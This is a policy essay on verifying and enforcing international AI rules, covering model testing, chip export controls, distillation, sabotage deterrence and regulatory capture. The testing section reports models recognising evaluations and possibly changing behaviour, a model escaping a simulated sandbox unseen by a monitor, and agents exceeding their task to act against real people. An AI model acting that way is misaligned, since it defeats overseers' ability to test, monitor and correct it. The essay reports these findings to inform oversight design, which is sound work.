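Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how free they are to speak. If 50 people know and each independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 78 percent. With ten people, it is about 26 percent. AI agents could make a report less likely, because a company that automates more of its research needs fewer people who might object.

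Staff are also more likely to report violations in some countries than in others. An engineer in California can rely on state law and find a lawyer or a journalist, while one in an authoritarian state may be risking prison and the safety of relatives. Staff reports would therefore probably expose more violations in democracies, which would give democratic governments grounds to ask for stronger technical checks on authoritarian states.

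### Testing finished models

Government institutes and independent evaluators already test frontier models, but mostly on terms the developer accepts. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, in September 2026 Anthropic left the UK's AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. AISI did test an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. Voluntary access is useful for research, but a treaty can't depend on it because a developer could withhold the model that most needs testing.

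Some outside reviews involve no testing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a company report for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, working only from the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, although it redacted nothing. METR expects different terms in future. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find weak reasoning, but they have to take most of the company's facts on trust.

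A test provides stronger evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has that ability. If it doesn't, the testers may have given it poor tools, or the model may have held back.

Models increasingly recognise that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it could do otherwise. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a good result is little evidence of how it will behave in use.

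The 96 percent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 did this. Anthropic looked for more direct evidence in its own audits, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The awareness could have made the model more careful than usual or had only trivial effects.

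Reading what a model writes doesn't reliably reveal whether it knows it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Models can also now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

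AISI also measured how often models could escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to how often a released model would escape. It is better evidence that inspectors can't rely on activity logs alone. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

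Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) recommend using game theory to design evaluations that account for strategic reasoning by models. A tester would work out how a model would act if it were trying to pass, and choose tests that still give useful information in that case. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals as well as its answers, so they can look for signs that the model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so.

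Inspection and secrecy conflict most when inspectors study a model's internals, because a rival that copied the weights could run the model itself. Confidential computing could protect the weights during a fixed test with a short result. But research on internals is exploratory, so inspectors often decide what to examine next after seeing something odd, and each further question can reveal more about the model. States could have an AI system that both sides trust do the exploring and report only its conclusion, but they would first have to verify that system.

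Inspectors can more easily check that a company has deployed the model it submitted for testing. Software can calculate a short digital fingerprint from the weights, and changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint. An inspector can compare the fingerprints of the tested and deployed models without seeing the weights, provided that secure hardware confirms which model is running. Testing the public version of a product cannot replace this check, because a company or government may be using a more capable model in private.

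Testing dangerous abilities also creates risks. AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its testing. An international testing centre would need similar protections, and its members would have to agree on who was responsible if an agent escaped.

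### Checks between allies and between rivals

Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. Much of this is already possible for companies that operate openly under their host state's law, and California's SB 53 is an early attempt at it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims.

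Allies could build on laws like this. Britain could send staff to watch an American test, for example, and Japan could accept the result if its own experts could repeat part of it. Allies could also share incident reports, compare chip sales and agree to protect each other's whistleblowers. Mistakes would be embarrassing but rarely dangerous, because allies can usually ask for more information and have little reason to suspect a secret weapons programme. Allies still compete commercially, so developers would want guarantees that their secrets wouldn't reach foreign competitors.

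Each rival has to assume that the other government will help hide violations. The United States and China could still exchange lists of their largest data centres and allow visits to count chips and interview some staff. Each would also use its intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites. These measures could give each side reasonable confidence that the other was following a rule about how many chips a large site holds. They would give much less confidence that it was obeying a ban on training a model with a particular ability, because neither side can yet see what the other's chips are doing without endangering the other's secrets.

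Closing that gap requires chips that resist tampering by a hostile owner, devices that check network traffic, and small computing centres that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Allies are well placed to run the first trials because they can attack each other's prototypes and report the flaws. But rivals would need to help design the equipment, or they would suspect that it contained a way to spy on them.

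A third country might also help check compliance. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* warns that AI arms control will fail without the means to check commitments, and proposes Australia for the job. Australia has the technical skills and a smaller stake in the AI race than the United States or China. But it is a close American ally and shares intelligence with Washington, so China would probably insist on its own inspectors or a joint team.

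## How rules could be enforced across borders

When inspectors discover a violation, someone still has to act on it. Suppose a developer in one coalition state releases a powerful model without the outside tests that the common rules require, and an engineer reports this to the inspectors. Someone has to decide whether the report is true, impose a penalty, and later decide whether the developer has done enough for it to be lifted. The developer's host state can do all of this under its own law. Other states have to persuade the host state to act or put pressure on it.

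### From a report to a penalty

| Step | Host state acts against its developer | Other states act against the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | Officials search offices and question staff under oath | They depend on visits the host allows, whistleblowers and intelligence |
| Deciding | An agency decides and a court can overrule it | A treaty body decides, or each state decides for itself |
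| What the violator loses | Money, or permission to offer the model | Chips, market access or shared information |
| Who else suffers | Mainly the developer's customers | Unrelated businesses on both sides |
| How it ends | The developer fixes the problem and the agency confirms it | The host changes its conduct and the other states accept that it has |

A host state can act quickly, as the US government did in June 2026 when a single order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. But it may not want to act if the developer supplies its army or is ahead of a foreign rival. Other states then have to pressure the host government to change its mind, and that pressure often hurts people who had nothing to do with the violation. If the coalition puts tariffs on the host's exports, for example, the host's farmers may lose more than the developer.

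An accused state can also block a finding against it if every member has to agree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) avoided this problem in 1995 by making a panel's ruling take effect unless every member objects, including the winner. An AI coalition could similarly let an independent panel establish the facts and have the other members vote on the response. The panel would have to work much faster than the WTO, whose disputes often take years.

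The members should also agree beforehand on what will end a penalty. For instance, they could restore access to chips within 30 days of the developer completing the missing tests, which gives the host a reason to order them. This works less well if the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall them. The penalty can then only discourage the next violation.

### The Montreal Protocol

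In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-member could avoid the trade ban by showing that it met the same limits. Poorer countries had more time to comply, and a fund paid for new equipment.

Every UN member had joined by 2009, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals. The trade ban was only part of the reason, since companies also developed affordable substitutes. When Russia told the other parties in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, they restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories. Russia ended production in 2000.

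Atmospheric monitoring also helped enforce the protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The other parties didn't need to impose trade penalties, because the Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

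An AI coalition could copy the trade rule by selling chips to any state that meets its safety standards, whether or not that state has joined. It could also pay for testing laboratories in poorer countries. But air monitoring can't detect a secret training run, and a government that gives up a frontier model has no cheap substitute for it.

### Public lists and banking standards

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends learning from two financial bodies whose standards are formally voluntary but have consequences in practice.

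The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Experts from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses normally gets about a year to make progress. If it makes too little, it agrees to a plan with deadlines and goes on a public "grey list". It comes off the list after a visit confirms that it has carried out the plan. The FATF asks its members to take stronger measures against countries on its "black list", such as North Korea and Iran.

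The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can't fine anyone, so most of the cost to a listed country comes from banks and investors who become wary of it. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, or $3.8 billion for a country with a $50 billion economy. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by 2006 all of them had changed enough to come off the list. It is much less clear how far money laundering fell, since a country can pass a good law and then rarely use it.

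A similar AI list could name states that let developers skip safety tests. It would put the most pressure on countries that want foreign investors to build data centres. The United States and China would face less pressure, because investors and customers would find it hard to avoid their AI companies.

Central banks from large industrial economies set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974. Its Basel III standards, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, require a bank to have shareholders' capital worth at least 7 percent of its assets, adjusted for risk. Each country writes the standards into its own law, because they have no legal force by themselves, and its regulators inspect the banks and punish violations.

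Large international banks raised this capital ratio from about 7 percent in 2011 to about 13 percent a decade later. But the committee can do little about a member that weakens the rules. In 2014 its reviewers graded the EU's version "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty. In 2019 the United States loosened some requirements for medium-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. The EU has also delayed part of the newest standards, partly because it feared its banks would be at a disadvantage to American ones.

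The Basel approach is probably the easiest of these to apply to AI. Members could agree on a minimum safety test, and each national agency would enforce it against its own developers. The delays in banking suggest that a race between developers would tempt governments to weaken the test, so the coalition would also need to review the agencies and reward good grades with something valuable. Access to chips is the most valuable reward that some likely members control.

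### Where chip controls apply

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic, calls access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

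Until recently, a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is.

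The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". One unit is a trillion operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 16,000 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At the realistic training speed used earlier, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore allows modest research but makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they are linked closely enough to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips across several buildings. A licence can also become necessary if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips.

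Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the US government considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

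Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter controls on the chips they can buy. The United States would decide whether a government had tolerated evasion and impose the penalty itself. This is quicker than a vote in a treaty body, but a country such as Malaysia would have no neutral panel to hear its side.

### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

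The new rule affected business almost immediately. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that people familiar with Moonshot expect the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It adds that the rule could delay the next flagship model of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, into 2027.

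These are forecasts from unnamed people, and Chinese companies may have reasons to exaggerate or play down their difficulties. Still, a company doesn't usually give up a $150 million deal over a rule it expects to evade easily. It is less clear how long the delay will last. In November Z.AI released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If that is right, better engineering has already made up for some of the missing chips.

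Smuggling can also weaken export controls on chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with conspiring to send China servers worth about $2.5 billion through a company in Southeast Asia, Fortune (2026) reported. Prosecutors did not accuse Supermicro itself. In December they charged another man and alleged that the smugglers used fake servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). If the allegation is true, inspectors need to examine the chips inside the servers, because counting the servers would not have exposed the fraud.

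The confirmed cases are only part of the trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that computing power equal to nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips had reached China by the end of 2025, less than half of its median estimate of the true total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified three likely routes to Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents behind this report, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026).

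China's own chips can replace only a small part of what the controls block. A page from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce about 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. China has more room to make up for weak chips with electricity. Chhabra notes that it added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. But a company can't use spare electricity for AI until it has enough chips.

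### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it with a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

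Export controls do little to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on another model's answers, because those answers are only text. Buying 10 billion tokens of answers at $10 per million would cost $100,000, far less than the research behind the original model. The developer still needs chips to train the student, so distillation weakens chip controls without cancelling their effect.

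American developers have responded by trying to detect the accounts and make their models' answers less useful for training. One person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that these safeguards had helped delay its flagship. This suggests that private companies can enforce some restrictions themselves, but also that they decide whom to cut off. A developer might block an honest researcher who sends many unusual questions, and that researcher would have nowhere obvious to appeal.

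Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal, and has an obvious commercial interest in this. A ban could protect research spending and stop dangerous abilities from spreading into models with weaker safeguards. But a broad ban could also prevent small companies from using lawful outputs to compete. A narrow ban on using false identities to evade a developer's restrictions would cover the conduct Anthropic describes without restricting ordinary distillation.

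### Keeping a lead or enforcing a safety rule

Chip export controls can preserve an American lead even if China never changes its behaviour, but they can enforce a safety rule only if China gets something for complying. Suppose a state loses 3 units of value by following the rule and would gain 5 from the chips it can't buy. Complying leaves it 2 units better off if the ban is lifted in return, but 3 worse off if the ban stays. The coalition would have to restore more than 60 percent of the chips' value to make compliance worthwhile.

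The November rule doesn't include this exchange. A Chinese developer that passed every safety test would need the same licence as one that ran none, because the requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters. US officials review applications case by case, so they could take safety into account, but they have not promised to approve developers that meet a safety standard.

The United States has shown that it can relax the controls. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and the resulting rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). In return, he asked for a quarter of the sales revenue. He could have asked for outside tests of the models that Chinese companies trained on the chips.

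Anthropic argues that a US lead of 12 to 24 months would make talks with China more productive, because the United States would have more to bargain with. That is plausible, but a lead helps in a negotiation only if the United States is willing to give up some of it. One compromise would be to restrict the newest chips and offer older ones to developers that pass agreed tests.

Such tests could target weak safeguards. In results that Anthropic cites, the US government's AI testing centre found that a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common method for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. A coalition could offer chips to developers whose models refused far more of these requests. It would have to hold its own developers to the same standard, or China would have good reason to see the offer as a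 way to keep it behind.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher form of enforcement for the most extreme case, when a state is about to gain overwhelming power through AI. They expect a rival state to sabotage the project, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. They argue that if every state expects this, none will try to race ahead alone.

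This approach is attractive because rivals don't have to trust each other or agree on a treaty. Large data centres are also hard to hide and depend on vulnerable power and cooling systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Deterrence requires each side to know what will provoke an attack. A missile launch is a clear event, whereas AI abilities improve gradually and no single training run is certain to give one state a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival makes a secret bid for dominance in 5 percent of years. Intelligence agencies notice 90 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Over a century, they would raise about 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. If each alarm led to sabotage, about two thirds of the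 attacks would come in years when the rival had made no bid.

A state that suffered an attack might well retaliate, especially if its military used the same data centre. It could also blame the wrong country. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without orders from any government, and a similar attack on a power grid during a crisis could look like sabotage.

Sabotage may also delay a project less than its supporters hope. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand machines at an Iranian uranium plant by 2010. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. An AI developer can restart training from a saved copy of its model, and may hide the next attempt better. The threat of sabotage could still make governments more willing to negotiate limits, but it would not work well for enforcing routine testing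 duties, because a nuclear power's threat to bomb another over a missing safety report would not be believed.

### When the strongest member breaks the rules

If the United States joined a coalition and then excused its developers from outside tests, or let its military secretly train a model above an agreed limit, the other members would be trying to punish the country that supplies most of their chips and defends many of them.

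Existing bodies have often been lenient with their strongest members. Even a sound finding may have no effect when the accused members can influence the vote. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF did not put it on its grey list or black list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from it. In 2003 EU finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany, which had both broken the limit on budget deficits.

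Even a fair ruling may not help a small country. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 an arbitrator let it retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The United States, whose economy produced more than that every minute, did not lift the restrictions. It has since weakened the WTO's dispute system by blocking new judges for the appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in 2019.

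Larger members acting together have done better. In 2003, after the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, the EU threatened to tax $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from politically important states. President George W. Bush withdrew the tariffs that December. The EU, Japan and other members of an AI coalition could respond similarly to an American violation, for instance by suspending sales of the models involved. They would need to agree on their response before joining, because afterwards Washington could offer each member a separate deal.

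Other members could also ask the United States to write its duties into federal law before the coalition begins sharing sensitive information. Otherwise American courts might be unable to enforce those duties. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas courts, because Congress had not made it part of domestic law. A president couldn't repeal a statute alone, and the statute could let an independent evaluator or an affected company sue if a president stopped enforcing the tests.

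A statute would do much less about a secret military project. Foreign inspectors might never hear of the project, and American courts often defer to the government on national security. Member states would have to rely on whistleblowers, their own intelligence agencies and the members of Congress who oversee classified programmes.

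## How companies capture rule-makers, and the evidence in AI policy

Strict enforcement does little good if companies have already shaped the rules to suit themselves, and they often have a better chance of shaping them than the public does. In the classic economic explanation, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". People now closely associate the article with "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

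### Why industry organises and the public does not

Suppose a change in AI law would save five developers $100 million each and cost 250 million people $4 each. The public would lose $1 billion, twice what the developers gain. But each developer could sensibly spend millions of dollars on lobbyists, while most people would lose more than $4 worth of time just reading the bill. Stigler concluded that voters have good reason to stay ignorant of most such policies. A politician who refuses an industry's request therefore wins few votes and makes the industry a determined opponent.

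Even people who know about the change may not fight it. Mancur Olson's *collective action* (2008), which summarises an argument he first published in 1965, explains that people can free-ride on political campaigns, as with treaties, because everyone benefits from a success whether or not they helped. A member who acts alone receives a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten equal members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Small groups therefore organise more easily. Large ones usually need some extra reward or pressure, as when a union makes membership a condition of employment. Olson observed that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them.

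Stigler also explained why industries seek regulation when they could ask for cash. American limits on oil imports cost the public at least $5 billion a year, and he thought $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. But existing refiners would have had to share the cash with any company that entered the business. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out, and noted that the federal airline regulator had not allowed any new major carrier since 1938.

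Some of his evidence was quite direct. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. His statistics on professional licensing were much weaker. He tried to explain when states began licensing 11 occupations, using the size of each occupation and the share of its members in large cities, but he conceded that the results were "not robust".

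Frontier AI developers are few and have a lot at stake, so the theory predicts that they will be influential. It is less useful for predicting what they will ask for, because they disagree with each other about regulation. They also face organised opponents, such as publishers and film studios.

### Information, jobs and shared outlook

Companies can also influence officials by controlling what information reaches them. An official deciding how long a safety test should take may find that only the developers have run one. The developers can answer the official's questions honestly, leave out awkward facts or overwhelm the official with technical detail.

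Companies can also influence officials through the prospect of future jobs. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, lists jobs after politics among the rewards an industry can offer in Stigler's theory. An official who hopes to join an AI company has a reason not to offend it, and one who has already moved there can call former colleagues in government. But a government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would struggle to find people who understand frontier models.

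Officials may also come to share the industry's worldview. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this cultural capture and think it more likely to weaken rules than to create barriers for newcomers, because every company can agree on a message of less regulation. It is very hard to detect, since an official may agree with an industry because the industry is right.

### A test for capture

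Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that is clear enough for others to challenge
- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's
- evidence that the industry deliberately acted to cause the shift, and that its action plausibly caused a significant part of it

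A company's motive to capture a regulator does not prove that it did so. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that the agency would increasingly take the railways' view. His letter contains no evidence of what the agency later did, yet scholars have repeatedly cited it as proof that the railways captured the agency.

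Capture also varies in strength. Suppose an AI law would bring net benefits of $10 billion a year without lobbying. If lobbying cuts this to $4 billion, Carpenter and Moss would call it weak capture, and the law is still better than nothing. If lobbying makes the law do more harm than good, the capture is strong, and legislators should repeal or replace the law. Deregulation can itself result from capture, though Stigler's followers often treated any capture as a reason to deregulate. Carpenter and Moss call capture "corrosive" when companies weaken rules that protect the public. Stigler worried more about established companies using strict rules to shut out rivals.

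Private conversations leave few records, so some real capture will not meet the high standard of proof. Carpenter and Moss accept this, and they consider false accusations of capture the more common error.

### What experts said in interviews

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. The experts, most of them American, included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

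| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives put their case to officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or supply the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or publicise favourable ones | 9 |
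| Status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies sponsor content or build ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies or executives support politicians | 4 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Companies' use of rules against competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert thought the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

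Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random or approach anyone then working for a general-purpose AI developer. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted some answers. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any law. They are also becoming dated. Few experts named donations in early 2024, but the industry has since begun spending heavily on congressional elections.

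The interviews also show how hard it is to agree on the public interest, the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the experts differed on the other goals.

### What news reports can show about causes

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted the tactics they associate with capture into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to speculative research. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The researchers had shared 25 of the articles among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

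How common a tactic seems depends heavily on who picks the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers had shared but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the shared articles and 5 percent of the Reuters reports.

Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They identified exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one in common in another 44, and none in common in the remaining 35. They reached the final figure of 249 by settling their differences through discussion.

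The list of mechanisms is also very broad, including breaches of copyright law, hype about new technology and public complaints that rules are unfair. A company that breaks copyright law has not changed the law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of the 249 instances are at best evidence that a company tried to influence policy.

Birhane and colleagues say their results don't establish causal effects. A news report can show that an executive met a minister who later dropped a rule, but rarely what the minister would have done without the meeting. News reports may also miss the most successful lobbying because it happens in private, while failed public campaigns get plenty of coverage. Comparing each draft of a law with what companies had asked for would give stronger evidence, as would comparing officials who met lobbyists with similar officials who did not.

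### Lobbying over the EU AI Act and its Code

Such a comparison is at least partly possible for the AI Act. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. If the EU had set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the Canadian developer in the earlier example would not automatically have faced the strictest duties, because its model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

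Companies had access to rule-makers. One interviewee said that industry accounted for 77 percent of registered meetings on AI with senior European Commission figures in 2023. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral, then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some requirements. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for developers of the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

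Opponents of binding duties lost the main argument. The December 2023 compromise on the EU AI Act kept those duties, though it excused open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models posed systemic risk. There is good evidence that companies tried to influence the rules, but less that they caused a harmful shift in policy. France and Germany had their own reasons to want successful European AI companies, and many independent researchers also favoured an exemption for open-source models.

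The Code of Practice is a more promising case for critics. Birhane and colleagues cite a complaint that successive drafts grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. If the complaint is accurate, policy moved in a direction many developers wanted, and developers took part in the drafting. But so did hundreds of other organisations, and the American government also objected to the Code. The drafters may have decided that some risks to rights were too hard to measure in a model that companies could use for thousands of purposes. Comparing their reasons for each deletion with the developers' written requests would help show whether developers' influence weakened the Code.

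Even if lobbying weakened the Act and the Code, the capture was probably weak. The Commission can still fine developers, and Meta refused to sign the Code, which it is unlikely to have done if the Code had given it everything it wanted.

### Company staff on standards committees

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and secure, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. A standards committee can therefore weaken the law by choosing an easy accuracy test, without a vote by legislators.

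Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that about 55 percent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and about 9 percent came from civil society. One reason is the cost of taking part. If drafting a standard takes a specialist 40 days a year, a large company can afford that far more easily than a charity with five staff.

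Companies also have much of the expertise, and a committee without their engineers could write a standard nobody can follow. The number of company seats is therefore weak evidence of capture. Stronger evidence would be company members voting down a test that independent laboratories found reliable and replacing it with one their own products passed more easily.

The committee also missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI. Companies gained time from this, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that some were slowing standards work on purpose. But committees that work by consensus are often late, and this one had to write standards for a technology that kept changing. Without evidence such as internal emails or a pattern of baseless objections, the delay fails the third part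 of Carpenter and Moss's test.

These standards mostly concern high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants. The duties of frontier developers rest mainly on the Code for now, so companies that captured the committee would do more immediate harm to job applicants than to the control of dangerous models.

### AI money in the 2026 US elections

Much more information is public about money in American elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the November 2026 congressional elections. Much of this money went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. The centre campaigns for stricter limits on political money.

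The two main networks wanted different laws. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a large venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) says such spending aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

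*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. Even with that condition, a gift that covers an organisation's other costs can free the rest of its budget for campaigning.

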